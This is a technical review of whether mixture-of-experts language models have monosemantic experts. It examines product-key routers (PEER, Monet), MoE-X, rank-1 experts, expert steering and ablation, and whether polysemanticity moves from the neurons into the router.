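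$$s_{ij} = q_1 \cdot c_i + q_2 \cdot c'_j$$

To find the 16 best experts, the router takes the 16 best first halves and the 16 best second halves, adds up the scores of the 256 possible pairs, and keeps the top 16. This can't miss any of the best experts, because an expert whose first half is outside the top 16 scores lower than the 16 experts that combine the same second half with a top-16 first half. The router makes 2,048 half-length comparisons instead of a million full-length ones. Eight heads, each with its own query, search the same pool of experts, so up to 128 experts run per token.

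With the larger of two compute budgets, a model with one PEER layer in the middle had lower perplexity on web text (16.45) than a model with 128 full-sized experts in that layer (17.12) or a dense model (18.31). The router used nearly all of the experts, and its weights were spread about as widely as if 360,000 experts had shared them equally. But "Mixture of A Million Experts" reports neither the length of the keys nor any test of whether the experts are monosemantic.

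### Is each half-key polysemantic?

Product keys make experts overlap by design. Each PEER expert shares one of its halves with 2,046 others. If the halves have equal length and the unshared halves are orthogonal, the two full keys have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The scores also constrain one another, since for any two first halves $i$ and $k$ and any two second halves $j$ and $l$,

$$s_{ij} + s_{kl} = s_{il} + s_{kj}$$

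To see what this does, give spices to expert (1,1) and contracts to expert (2,2), and let each concept add its strength to the scores of both its halves. A token with spices at strength 1 and contracts at strength 0.6 then produces these scores:

| Expert | Concept it holds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | Spices | 2.0 |
| (1,2) | Tennis | 1.6 |
| (2,1) | Knitting | 1.6 |
| (2,2) | Contracts | 1.2 |

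Tennis and knitting both rank above contracts, although the token contains neither tennis nor knitting. All four experts fit in 16 places, but five concepts would produce 25 pairs, only five of them correct. Using several heads can avoid this problem, because one head can search for spices while another searches for contracts.

If every expert held one concept, each half-key would serve 1,024 concepts. These might have something in common, perhaps with first halves standing for subjects and second halves for parts of speech, like the pair of experts for Spanish verbs in the earlier example. If they were unrelated, the half-key would be polysemantic even though each full key had a single meaning.

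PEER's half-keys are used on too many tokens to be narrow. PEER selects up to 128 experts per token, and each expert uses one of 1,024 first halves. An evenly used half-key is therefore selected on up to an eighth of all tokens, the same share as an expert in gpt-oss-20b. The pressure to be either broad or polysemantic now falls on the half-keys instead of the experts, and each pair of half-keys works as a combination code built in by the designer.

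### Monet

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, designed their model specifically to have monosemantic experts. They wanted a very large number of experts in every layer, which PEER makes expensive. By their estimate, a model with 1.3 billion active parameters would need another 103 billion to hold a million PEER experts per layer. Monet saves memory by factoring the experts as well as the keys. In one version, each layer stores 512 bottom halves and 512 top halves, and any bottom half can combine with any top half:

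$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b_i) + b'_j$$

This gives 262,144 experts per layer. Another version splits the experts into left and right halves instead.

In Monet's 1.4-billion-parameter model, the paper's formulas give each half-key 1,024 dimensions, although the parameter counts fit 2,048 better. Either is enough for all 512 half-keys on one side of a head to be orthogonal. Monet's router is therefore less cramped than the number of experts suggests, and its difficulties come mainly from the pairing of half-keys.

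PEER picks the best pairs from its candidates, but Monet runs every pair of selected halves and weights each pair by the product of two routing weights, $g_i$ and $g'_j$. Leaving out the biases, the output of one head is

$$\sum_i \sum_j g_i\,g'_j\,V_j\,\sigma(U_i x) = \Big(\sum_j g'_j V_j\Big)\Big(\sum_i g_i\,\sigma(U_i x)\Big)$$

On the right-hand side, the head mixes the selected bottom halves, mixes the selected top halves, and applies one mixture to the other, with no separate term for each pair. In the example above, a single Monet head can't run the experts for spices and contracts without also running those for tennis and knitting. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the full layer adds the outputs of eight such heads.

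The number of experts is also a poor measure of how many different things a layer can compute. Each bottom half in that model has 16 neurons, so the layer has 8,192, which is four times the width of the hidden state and the usual size for a dense feed-forward layer. The code in the paper's appendix computes all of them for every token and then applies routing weights, many of which are zero. Elhage and colleagues expected less superposition in models that spend compute only on the neurons that fire, but this implementation spends it on every neuron.

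### How monosemantic are Monet's experts?

Park and colleagues published the tokens with the highest routing scores for a selection of experts. Some lists are convincing. One expert responds to the names of US states and another to "Bay" in "Bayesian". Other labels fit less well. In the list for an expert labelled "Bay Areas", seven of the ten tokens are "Water", mostly from the names of water authorities. The expert for chemical compounds also responds to "Formula F1" and to the hormones T3 and T4, so it may detect letters followed by digits. An expert labelled "Idiot" also responds to the start of "idolatrous". The lists show only each expert's highest-scoring tokens, where any unit looks most selective.

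In a broader test, Park and colleagues removed experts by subject. They counted an expert as specialised if its routing probability for one of 14 exam subjects was at least twice that for any other. Removing the 39,551 biology experts lowered accuracy in biology from 40.5% to 35.8%. The next largest drop was 1.9 points, in health, which is closely related. In other subjects, the model's accuracy was too low for the test to work. In mathematics, it scored 25.3% on questions with four options, barely above guessing, before any experts were removed.

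The results for programming languages are stronger. Removing the Python experts from a version trained on code lowered the share of Python problems it solved within 100 attempts by 30.6 percentage points. For the other five languages, the share fell by an average of 1.1 points.

Both tests show that experts with related roles can be found and removed together, but not that each expert holds one concept, since biology and Python are far too broad to be single concepts. By my count from the paper's figures, about 32% of the experts were specialised in at least one of the 14 subjects.

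The pairing may create some of this specialisation. Suppose a bottom half and a top half are each 1.5 times as likely to be selected for biology as for any other subject. Neither meets the threshold of two. If the router selects them independently within each subject, the pair is $1.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25$ times as likely to be selected for biology, so it counts as a biology expert. Labelling the 1,024 halves instead of the 262,144 pairs would show how much of the specialisation comes from multiplying weak preferences.

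### Routing by expected sparsity

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes MoE-X, which has only 8 experts per layer and selects 2, but is designed to keep most neurons inside those experts inactive. Each expert uses ReLU, and the router selects the experts with the fewest predicted active neurons.

Running every expert to count its active neurons would defeat the purpose, so the router estimates the number. It treats an expert's input weights as random draws from a normal distribution. The inputs to the expert's neurons then also follow a normal distribution, with a mean $m_j$ and a spread $s_j$ that depend on the token. The expected number of active neurons out of $D$ is

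$$D\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_j}{s_j}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an expert with 2,048 neurons, a ratio of −1 gives about 325 active neurons and a ratio of −0.5 gives about 632, so the router prefers the first. There are no separate keys, because the estimate comes from the expert's own weights.

This criterion doesn't refer to concepts. An expert can have few active neurons on many unrelated kinds of text, even text it doesn't help predict, although training for prediction should discourage that. MoE-X is therefore an attempt to make neurons monosemantic, not the selection of experts.

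Yang and colleagues tested it on chess, where the true features are known. They trained small models on the written moves of games and checked how well the internal activations matched properties of the board, using two measures. Coverage is the average score of the best single unit for each property, and reconstruction is how well the whole board can be recovered.

| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
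|---|---|---|
| Dense, GPT-2 style | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| PEER | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Monet, bottom and top halves | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, left and right halves | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| Ordinary mixture, 8 experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X, 8 experts | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The two designs with the most experts did worse than the dense model, while the two with only eight experts did better. Yang and colleagues suspect the cause is product keys, which make the experts' scores depend on one another. That explanation fits the argument about half-keys, but they didn't train a version with independent keys, and the designs also differ in other ways. Their chess models read single characters from a vocabulary of 32, so the ranking may not hold for language models.

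The new router improved reconstruction only slightly. Switching the ordinary mixture to ReLU raised the score from 0.734 to 0.829, and adding the router raised it to 0.840. On web text, automatically written descriptions of neurons in the smaller MoE-X were about as accurate as descriptions of sparse autoencoder latents for GPT-2, and descriptions of neurons in the larger MoE-X were more accurate.

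### Rank-1 experts in a small routing space

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) report the most detailed later test in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*. Their models have 8 layers with 1,024 experts each, and every expert is a single neuron, as in PEER. They call these rank-1 experts because each reads one direction of the hidden state and writes one direction back. The models are small, with 76 to 84 million parameters, and were trained only on Wikipedia articles.

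The router projects the 1,024-dimensional hidden state to 64 dimensions, scales the result to length 1, and compares it with each expert's key, which the paper calls a centroid. An expert's logit is 30 times the cosine similarity, so an expert whose similarity is 0.1 higher than another's gets about 20 times the weight. One version selects 12 experts at once, while another selects 4 in each of three rounds and updates the token between rounds.

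| Design | Experts per layer | Key dimensions | Selected per token | Evidence on monosemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEER | 1,048,576 | not reported | up to 128 | chess test |
| Monet (1.4B) | 262,144 | 1,024 or 2,048 per half | all pairs of selected halves, in 8 heads | token lists, removal by subject and language, chess test |
| MoE-X | 8 | no separate keys | 2 | chess test and descriptions, for neurons |
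| Rank-1 experts | 1,024 | 64 | 12 at once, or 4 three times | output words, interventions |

Ternovtsii and Bilak labeled experts by multiplying each one's output direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn hidden states into word scores. The product shows which words the expert makes more likely. One expert promotes "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", and another promotes European capitals.

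They also followed the word "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank", and report that 86% of the experts changed. That figure makes the change sound larger than it was, because it counts the experts in both sets together. Two sets of four that share one expert contain seven distinct experts, so the overlap is one in seven, or 14.3%. Three of the four experts changed in each of the first two rounds of selection, and two of four changed in the third. One pair of phrases also can't show whether the change is due to the meaning of "bank" or to the other words unless it is compared with a pair in which the sense stays the same.

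*MoME* (2026) reports a larger test with such a comparison, in a model whose router selects stored memory vectors instead of experts. The test covers 670 pairs of word occurrences at 144 places in the model. Most routing heads selected similar memories when a word kept its sense and different ones when the sense changed. This context-dependent selection is therefore probably real, but it doesn't show that a memory or an expert serves only one sense.

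### "Monosemantic by construction"

Ternovtsii and Bilak describe rank-1 experts as "monosemantic by construction" because each has one input direction and one output direction. But so does every neuron in a dense feed-forward layer, and the polysemanticity of those neurons prompted this research.

A single input direction can respond to several concepts. If an expert's input direction has a dot product of 0.8 with a feature for dates and 0.6 with an unrelated feature for surgery, either feature activates the expert and produces the same output. These experts use the SiLU activation function, which gives slightly negative outputs for negative inputs, so an expert can promote its words on one kind of text and weakly suppress them on another. A single output direction can also raise the probability of several unrelated groups of words.

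Unlike a dense neuron, an expert runs only if its key is among the best matches, so a token about surgery may never reach the expert for dates. Herbst and colleagues found that neurons inside ordinary experts are less polysemantic than dense ones, and the same filtering could help here. But the keys are crowded into 64 dimensions, so the filtering is imperfect.

Ternovtsii and Bilak's own inspection of all 8,192 experts doesn't support the slogan either:

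| Kind of expert | Share |
|---|---|
| Ten most promoted words fit one category | 15% |
| Reads one concept and writes another | 8% |
| Very common tokens and formatting debris | 12% |
| Moderately polysemantic | 65% |

Even the 15% figure describes only the experts' outputs. An expert that promotes only European capitals could still run on text about football, treaties and air travel. Measuring what triggers the experts would require a random sample of the tokens on which each one runs, which Lasy and colleagues collected for larger experts. Ternovtsii and Bilak did examine inputs for grammar, and found that the most specialised experts in the first layer ran almost entirely on function words such as "were" and "or", which is good evidence that those experts have a coherent, though broad, role.

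### Steering, suppressing and rewriting experts

Interventions give better evidence that individual experts matter than labels do. Ternovtsii and Bilak steered the router by adding an expert's centroid to the token's position. Steering towards an expert for time words raised the probability of such words on 43 of 44 prompts, with a median increase of 321%. For a geographic expert, the median increase was 56%. Increases for eight other categories ranged from 3% to 84%.

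Because centroids overlap, steering towards one expert also favours its neighbours. Blocking a single expert is more specific. On suitable prompts, blocking one lowered the probability of time words by 33.7% and of geographic words by 23.2%, and also blocking up to 99 of the expert's neighbours made no further difference. Blocking the chosen expert had almost no effect on number words or on connectives such as "Moreover", because the router rarely selected that expert.

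Blocking random experts had no effect, but this is a weak control. The router selects at most 12 of 1,024 experts at a time, so a random expert usually wasn't going to run anyway. Blocking another expert that the router had selected would be a fairer comparison.

Replacing the output direction of the geographic expert lowered the probability of geographic words by 45.8% on relevant prompts and changed nothing on other prompts. So one tiny expert can account for much of the model's tendency to produce a certain kind of word. The expert might still have other functions that these prompts didn't require.

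Steering towards two experts at once gave different results within a layer and across layers:

| Experts steered | Increase when steered alone | Increase when steered together |
|---|---|---|
| Time and geography, both in layer 4 | 567% and 44% | 41% and 35% |
| Time in layer 4, numbers in layer 7 | 567% and 19% | 513% and 18% |

Two interventions in different layers have almost the same effects together as they do separately, but two in the same layer interfere with each other. Ternovtsii and Bilak attribute this to the router, because adding a centroid changes the token's similarity to every key in the layer. If the original position and the two centroids are orthogonal, adding one centroid gives a cosine similarity of 0.71 with it, while adding both gives 0.58 with each. The two experts also have to share the routing weight. This is interference in a crowded routing space, but with one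 pair of experts in each condition, it is hard to know how general it is.

Tests of single experts also miss anything that experts do only together. A model could spread a concept over several tiny experts that nearly always run together, and each would look unimportant or unrelated to the concept on its own. One could check for this kind of superposition by finding pairs selected together much more often than their separate frequencies predict, then running the earlier removal test for combination codes on those pairs. A layer of 1,024 experts has 523,776 pairs, so searching all of them is feasible. Ternovtsii and Bilak experimented with pairs, but they steered the router towards chosen experts rather than running this test.

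### Do the keys need to be short?

The same interventions work with an ordinary linear router. Ternovtsii and Bilak raised a single expert's logit in such a model and made geographic words up to 293% more likely. In the matching test with the cosine router, time words became 107% more likely. The two tests used different word categories, so they don't show which router is easier to steer.

They argue that cosine routing is more transparent because an expert's function can be read from its centroid. But a centroid is just a list of 64 numbers. They took their labels from the experts' output directions, which can be decoded the same way whichever router selects the expert.

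The short keys also make the model worse. In the companion paper, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, compared several routers for the same 1,024 experts:

| Router | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Linear, reading all 1,024 dimensions | 32.76 |
| Cosine, 341 dimensions | 33.14 |
| Cosine, 64 dimensions | 33.93 |
| Random keys, never trained | 35.03 |
| Fixed assignment by position | 36.04 |

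Widening the routing space from 64 to 341 dimensions closed two thirds of the gap to the linear router. Most of these results come from single runs, but the gap is larger than the variation between repeated runs of the 64-dimensional version, whose perplexity ranged from 33.93 to 34.37. The improvement is the most direct evidence here that having too few dimensions hurts a router for many experts.

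The random keys raise perplexity by only about one point, so experts can adapt to almost any consistent division of the tokens. Good performance with a thousand experts therefore doesn't mean that the router has learned a thousand concepts.

### What very many experts cost

Models with tiny experts are slow for their size because each token needs small pieces of data scattered across memory. *OmniMoE* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports 73 milliseconds for PEER and 6.7 milliseconds for its own model, which also uses single-neuron experts. The speedup comes from grouping the work by expert instead of by token. The OmniMoE router still picks a row and a column of a grid of experts and treats the two choices as independent, so the question about half-keys applies to it too. The model also has a dense network that runs on every token, and whatever that network learns bypasses the router.

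Monet avoids scattered memory access but gives up the usual savings in computation. The 1.4-billion-parameter model needs about 8% more computation than a comparable dense model, even though four layers share each routing decision. With a router in every layer, it would need 29% more. The better of Monet's two versions averaged 47.8% on eight benchmarks, compared with 48.4% for the dense model. At about 4 billion parameters, the averages were 51.1% for Monet and 52.0% for the dense model.

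The drawback was greater for rank-1 experts. A dense model with the same number of parameters as Ternovtsii and Bilak's reached a perplexity of 29.36, far better than their model's 33.93. The dense model used 93 times as much feed-forward computation per token, so its better result isn't surprising. But it also trained faster, taking 3.9 hours on the same kind of graphics card, while the model with 1,024 experts per layer took 7.4.

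## Has polysemanticity been reduced or only moved?

A design with very many experts can make each expert narrow while leaving the keys that select the experts crowded. In ordinary mixtures of experts, the mixing of concepts may similarly have moved from the neurons to the routing decision. Neurons inside their experts appear less polysemantic than neurons in dense models, but the router selects the same expert for unrelated inputs.

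Under the strong version of the relocation claim, the router gains as much polysemanticity as the experts lose, so the total stays the same. Under the weak version, the router gains some polysemanticity, but the total could still fall.

Researchers have met this problem before in dense language models. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) changed the activation function so that large activations suppress small ones. In models of up to 40 layers, the share of neurons that people could quickly interpret rose from about 35% to 60%. But the change alone made a model perform like one 30–50% smaller. Adding a normalisation step after the new function restored performance, but Elhage and colleagues came to suspect that this step also brought back superposition by rescaling small activations shared by many neurons. They had judged the neurons before that step, where such activations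 were easy to overlook. Someone who looks only inside the experts of a mixture could likewise overlook superposition elsewhere in the model.

### A common measure

To test for conservation, we need a unit that applies to a neuron, an expert and a router. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, use one that comes close. They take a known list of causes, measure how strongly a unit is associated with each, and scale the results to shares $p_c$ that add up to 1. The effective number of causes is then

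$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_c p_c \log p_c\Big)$$

A unit associated equally with four concepts scores 4, and a unit associated with only one scores 1. We could calculate each concept's share from how often a neuron fires on it, or how often the router selects an expert for it. For the router as a whole, we could measure how many concepts remain possible once we know which experts ran.

Mankash and colleagues provide the numbers for such a calculation. In an artificial task, one of 32 hidden causes generated each input, and a standard mixture selected 4 of 32 experts. The selected experts carried 2.97 nats of information about the cause. If the causes were equally common, the maximum would be $\log 32 \approx 3.47$ nats, and the missing 0.49 nats would correspond to about 1.6 remaining causes. The selection therefore came close to identifying the cause. But this router had as many experts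 as causes, and each input had only one cause, so the task did not require the router to combine unrelated causes.

Nobody has a full list of the concepts in a language model, and a finer list gives every unit a higher polysemanticity score. It is also unclear how to combine the router's score with those of thousands of neurons. The router would barely affect a plain average, and giving it half the weight would be arbitrary. Until someone settles this, the claim that "the total stays the same" has no definite meaning. The weak claim is easier to test because it requires only that the router accounts for some of the neurons' monosemanticity.

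### Fewer features per dimension in toy experts

The cleanest evidence for a real reduction in polysemanticity comes from the toy models of Chaudhari and colleagues, which repeat the compress-and-recover task of the original toy models but replace the single network with experts.

One comparison gave 20 features to a dense model with six hidden dimensions and to a mixture of three experts with two dimensions each. The dense model represented 10 of the features and the mixture 8. Any two features could interfere in the dense model, but features in different experts could not, because the mixture was designed to run only one expert per input.

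The amount of packing inside each expert isn't guaranteed by the design. Chaudhari and colleagues measured it as

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{e} p_e\,\frac{\|W^e\|_F^2}{m}$$

where $W^e$ is the matrix of expert $e$, $m$ is its number of hidden dimensions, and $\|W^e\|_F^2$ is the sum of its squared entries, which roughly counts the features it represents. With 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions in total, the dense model packed the most features into each dimension. Mixtures with 4, 10 and 20 experts packed progressively fewer and tended to stop at about one per dimension.

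The formula may account for part of the trend from 4 to 20 experts. These mixtures ran $k$ = 1, 2 and 5 experts per input. Dividing by $k$ is correct if $p_e$ is how often an expert runs, because those frequencies add up to $k$. But the paper also describes $p_e$ as the average gating weight, and those weights add up to 1. If $p_e$ is the average weight, an identical expert would score only a fifth as much in the 20-expert model as in the 4-expert one. The comparison between the dense model and the 4-expert mixture doesn't have this problem, and it also shows a reduction.

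The dense model reconstructed its inputs better than the mixture-of-experts models at every level of sparsity, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. Some of the reduction in superposition therefore came from representing fewer features, rather than from moving polysemanticity elsewhere or storing the same information in a better way.

Many experts also represented no feature monosemantically. Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 mixtures of ten experts each on 100 features. With ordinary random starting weights, this was true of 461 of the 1,000 experts, and another 387 represented exactly one feature monosemantically. When that feature was the only one active, the router selected the expert 67% of the time on average. Across all inputs containing the feature, the average was only 18%, so the feature usually went to experts that represented it less cleanly.

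### What the toy router gets for free

The router in these experiments computes its logits from the features before they are compressed. Each feature has its own coordinate, so the router can detect it without interference from the others. A router in a language model gets a hidden state in which the features already overlap. The toy models therefore can't show whether such a router would have to become more polysemantic as the experts become less so.

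The toy router is also large. In the 20-expert model, it has 20 × 100 = 2,000 weights, as many as all the expert matrices together. The dense model and the mixtures are equal in size in this comparison only because the router's weights aren't counted.

Chaudhari and colleagues also describe an extreme case with a separate expert for every possible set of active features. Each expert can then store its few features without superposition. With 100 features, of which five are active at a time, this takes 75,287,520 experts.

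If its input is uncompressed, a linear router can choose correctly among them by using the sum of each expert's five feature directions as that expert's row. The correct expert's logit is then the total strength of all five active features, while every other expert misses at least one of them and scores lower. But if the weakest active feature has strength 0.1, an expert that has an absent feature in its place scores only 0.1 less. In a superposed hidden state, a false reading of slightly more than 0.1 for the absent feature would make the router select the wrong expert. The experts in this construction are perfectly clean because the router alone distinguishes the features.

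Chaudhari and colleagues could have tested part of the relocation claim in their toy models, even with uncompressed inputs. If more than two of the 20 features affect the routing among three experts, their effects on the logits must overlap. Because the features are known, the columns of the router matrix show these effects, but the paper reports superposition only for the experts.

### Neurons in trained experts

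Herbst and colleagues looked for the same reduction in trained language models. They compared six mixtures with six dense models on 58 concepts, such as verbs, LaTeX superscripts, function calls in code and words that contain digits. They used k-sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier to detect a concept from only the $k$ neurons whose average activation differs most between tokens with and without the concept. If one neuron does nearly as well as 64, that neuron detects the concept by itself.

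Neurons in experts scored higher than neurons in dense models in nearly every comparison, and the gap was largest when the classifier used only one neuron. OLMoE, with about 1 billion active parameters, scored higher than the dense OLMo-7B. Models that ran a smaller fraction of their experts also scored higher. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128 experts, outscored Mixtral, which runs 2 of 8.

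But Herbst and colleagues tested dense neurons on all the sampled tokens and expert neurons only on tokens that the router had sent to their expert. They acknowledge that the router has already acted as a coarse filter. This makes sense for studying what happens inside an expert, but it means that an expert neuron's score also reflects the router's filtering.

The filter could even produce a high score without a good neuron. Each concept started with 5,000 tokens, half of them positive. If the router sends an expert mostly positive tokens, the sample left after filtering is no longer balanced, and the method as described doesn't rebalance it. When 90% of the remaining tokens are positive, a classifier that labels every token positive gets an F1 score of 0.95. Choosing the best expert for each concept would favour such cases. The score would then be attributed to the neuron even though the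 router had detected the concept.

Choosing the best expert also favours models with many experts. The dense models offer only 16 to 36 layers to choose from, while OLMoE has 1,024 experts across all its layers and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144. With even routing, each expert in Qwen3 would receive about 312 of the 5,000 tokens, and a quarter of those, about 78, would be used for testing. On a test of that size, the measured accuracy of an expert whose true accuracy is 90% would typically vary by about 3.4 percentage points. If the researchers chose experts by the same scores that they report, the best of 6,144 could look nearly perfect by luck. Mixtral has only 256 experts and about four times as many test tokens for each, so luck would help it less. This effect could therefore also explain the trend with routing sparsity.

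The reduction may still be real, since the gap is consistent across very different concepts and fits the toy models. To separate the neuron's contribution from the router's, one could test expert neurons on all tokens, counting their activation as zero whenever their expert doesn't run, or test dense neurons on only the tokens that the router sends to the expert. If the gap disappeared, the router's filter would explain it.

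### One meaning, given the expert

Suppose a neuron fires equally strongly on spice names and C preprocessor directives, and a large sample of text contains 100 tokens of each. Now suppose the neuron, with its weights unchanged, is in expert A of a layer whose router sends cooking text to A and code to another expert.

| When the neuron runs | Spice tokens it fires on | Directives it fires on | Effective number of concepts |
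|---|---|---|---|
| On every token, as in a dense layer | 100 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Only in expert A, with perfect sorting | 100 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Only in expert A, with 10 directives sent there by mistake | 100 | 10 | 1.4 |

The neuron now has one meaning, or nearly one, although the neuron itself has not changed. The label "spices" is correct only for text that the router sends to A. To predict what the neuron will do on a program that stores recipes, we also need to know where the router sends that program. In this sense the weak claim is true almost by definition. If a neuron has a clear meaning only because the router filters its input, a full explanation of the neuron has to include that filter.

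This doesn't make conservation true. An expert in gpt-oss-20b has 2,880 neurons. Suppose that each would respond to one thing in recipes and one thing in code. If the router sends recipes to this expert and code to another, one short rule removes 2,880 second meanings. The other expert needs neurons for the code, but they add nothing to the computation on recipes. But if the router instead sent expert A 2,880 unrelated narrow concepts, one for each neuron, every neuron would have one meaning and the description of the routing would need 2,880 entries, so we would have gained almost nothing.

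How much the total falls thus depends on how many neurons benefit from each distinction the router makes. Lasy and colleagues found that an expert's features are varied, but somewhat less so than a random draw, which suggests that real experts lie between the extremes. If, as they also suggest, an expert reuses its neurons for unrelated inputs, polysemantic routing would make the neurons more polysemantic, and there would be no trade-off between the router and the neurons.

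*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a similar problem with conditional meanings in a dense model. When researchers look at the sentences that most activate one neuron in the language model BERT, it seems to encode a single simple concept, but that concept is different for each of three sets of sentences. An expert's neuron is in a similar position because the router always selects the text it runs on. But its narrow meaning is more than an illusion as long as the routing stays the same, because the neuron doesn't run on the rest of the text.

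### Dictionaries indexed by expert

If the meaning of an expert's output depends on which expert produced it, knowing the expert should make the output easier to describe. *The Router Already Knows* (Bistras and Johnson, 2026) tested this at layer 15 of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which selects 8 of 128 experts for each token. Each expert had its own sparse autoencoder, which ran only when the router selected that expert. Each autoencoder had 512 latents, at most four of which could be active at once. After training on 10 million tokens, the autoencoders explained 51.8% of the variance in the experts' weighted outputs.

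A gain over an ordinary autoencoder could have come from extra parameters or from having fewer latents to search. They therefore compared three controls, which could also use up to 32 latents per token:

| How the dictionaries were assigned | Latents stored | Latents considered per token | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| By expert | 65,536 | 4,096 | 0.518 |
| By rank among the selected experts, large dictionaries | 65,536 | 65,536 | 0.481 |
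| By rank, small dictionaries | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.458 |
| By expert, but shuffled for each text sequence | 65,536 | 4,096 | 0.387 |

With assignment by rank, one dictionary handles whichever expert has the highest routing weight, another handles the second highest, and so on. The large version has as many parameters as the expert dictionaries, and the small version searches as many latents per token as they do. The shuffled version keeps the design of the expert dictionaries but does not give each expert a fixed dictionary, so each dictionary must describe the outputs of all 128 experts.

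The expert's identity helped even more when the dictionaries had to predict each output from the input that all the experts share. The dictionaries assigned by expert explained 0.432 of the variance, compared with 0.347 and 0.371 for the large and small rank dictionaries. The shuffled version explained only 0.118, but nothing indicated which of the eight experts' outputs it had to predict.

In this setting we can also use bits to check roughly whether polysemanticity has only moved. Naming 4 latents out of 512 for each of eight experts takes about 251 bits, and naming the eight experts takes up to 40 more. Naming 4 out of 8,192 for each of eight ranks takes about 379. So even when we include the bits for the routing decision, the expert dictionaries describe the outputs more accurately than the large rank dictionaries, and with fewer bits. By this measure, polysemanticity hasn't only moved.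 But the measure doesn't include the bits needed to explain why the router chose those experts, and that explanation would take many bits if the routing were polysemantic.

The advantage may also have a less interesting explanation. Each expert has 704 neurons, so its outputs lie in a space of at most 704 of the hidden state's 2,816 dimensions. Knowing the expert therefore rules out at least three quarters of the dimensions, whatever the outputs mean. Bistras and Johnson point this out and say they haven't measured how much of the gain it explains. They suggest a comparison that would keep the four largest contributions from each expert's own neurons, without training a dictionary.

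The experiment did not test whether people can interpret the latents. A dictionary can explain more variance even if its latents are as polysemantic as before, so the result is evidence that expert identity is useful for compression, but not that it makes the concepts clearer. The result also comes from one layer of one model after a short training run.

### Other places the mixing could go

Concepts that the router keeps apart can mix again in the hidden state, because the selected experts all add their outputs to it. Mankash and colleagues measured this in language models they trained on science and code. They had a language model describe each coordinate of a layer's output from passages where the coordinate was large, then judge how well the description fitted new passages. The resulting score, called specificity, is lower when a description fits other coordinates equally well. A dense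 model scored 0.375, while a standard mixture-of-experts model scored lower, at 0.268.

This doesn't show that the mixture's output has more superposition. In both models, randomly rotating the coordinates gave about the same score, so concepts don't line up with coordinates in either one. That could be true even if the concepts were orthogonal. The mixture scored low because its descriptions were nearly interchangeable, which would happen if a few strong directions contributed to almost every coordinate. Still, the result is a reason not to generalise from the neurons inside experts to the whole layer.

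Mankash and colleagues then gave each expert a single output coordinate of its own, and specificity rose to 0.523. Since such a coordinate gets no expert output unless the router selects its expert, this score measures the routing decision and the expert's computation together. That makes it better evidence against conservation than a test inside the expert, where the router's contribution goes uncounted. However, the judge saw only the passages where each coordinate was largest, and the design made the model worse at predicting text, with a loss of 2.417 nats against 2.220 for the standard mixture. (The standard mixture also had a third more parameters.)

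A mixture may also represent fewer features, as the toy mixtures did. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, trained a five-layer mixture and a five-layer dense model on the same billion tokens. They then fitted a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the hidden states of two models from one set of latents. Of its latents, 910 belonged mainly to the mixture, 3,226 mainly to the dense model and 18,940 to both. By that count, including the shared latents, the mixture had about 10% fewer features than the dense model.

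I wouldn't put much weight on the 10%. The crosscoder's latents are allocated wherever they reduce its error most, so the dense model could have received more for other reasons, for example because its activations are larger or more variable. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati didn't examine what the latents mean, and some of the "shared" ones had opposite directions in the two models. Still, experts can become less polysemantic because the model represents fewer features, and comparing neurons alone wouldn't reveal this.

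It's also possible that dense models already selected which computation to use for each token. In *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, Boix-Adsera (2025) trained sparse mixtures to imitate single feed-forward layers from three small dense models. On real hidden states, the mixtures could match dense networks trained to imitate the same layers, while running fewer neurons. On random inputs with the same mean and covariance, they had no significant advantage. He argues that the mixtures do well on real hidden states because only a few features are active in each one, so only part of the layer's computation matters for any one token.

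His proof for linear functions uses one single-neuron expert per feature and a router that finds the active features, which he compares to the encoder of a sparse autoencoder. If dense layers already do something like this, adding a router moves some of the existing work of distinguishing features out of the neurons and into a separate component. However, imitating a dense layer well doesn't prove that the layer works this way internally.

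### Would moving it still help?

Even if much of the polysemanticity has moved to the router, the move could still make the model easier to understand. A layer of gpt-oss-20b has 92,160 neurons in its experts but only 32 routing logits. Each logit is also simpler than a neuron, because it is a weighted sum of the hidden state, whereas a neuron multiplies two different functions of its input. If we know the features in the hidden state, we can add up their contributions to an expert's routing margin. We can also easily record which experts are selected, so we can check exactly when a neuron's label is supposed to apply.

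A router can be hard to describe even though it is small and linear. The hidden state it multiplies is complicated, so we still need a dictionary of features to say what the router responds to. Lasy and colleagues had such a dictionary, but their descriptions predicted the routing only moderately well.

Labels that depend on routing are also fragile. If someone steers the router towards expert A on a page of code, the "spice" neuron will fire on preprocessor directives. Pruning can unintentionally have the same effect, because the removed expert's tokens go to the remaining experts. Neurons in those experts keep their weights but receive different text, so their old labels may no longer be right.
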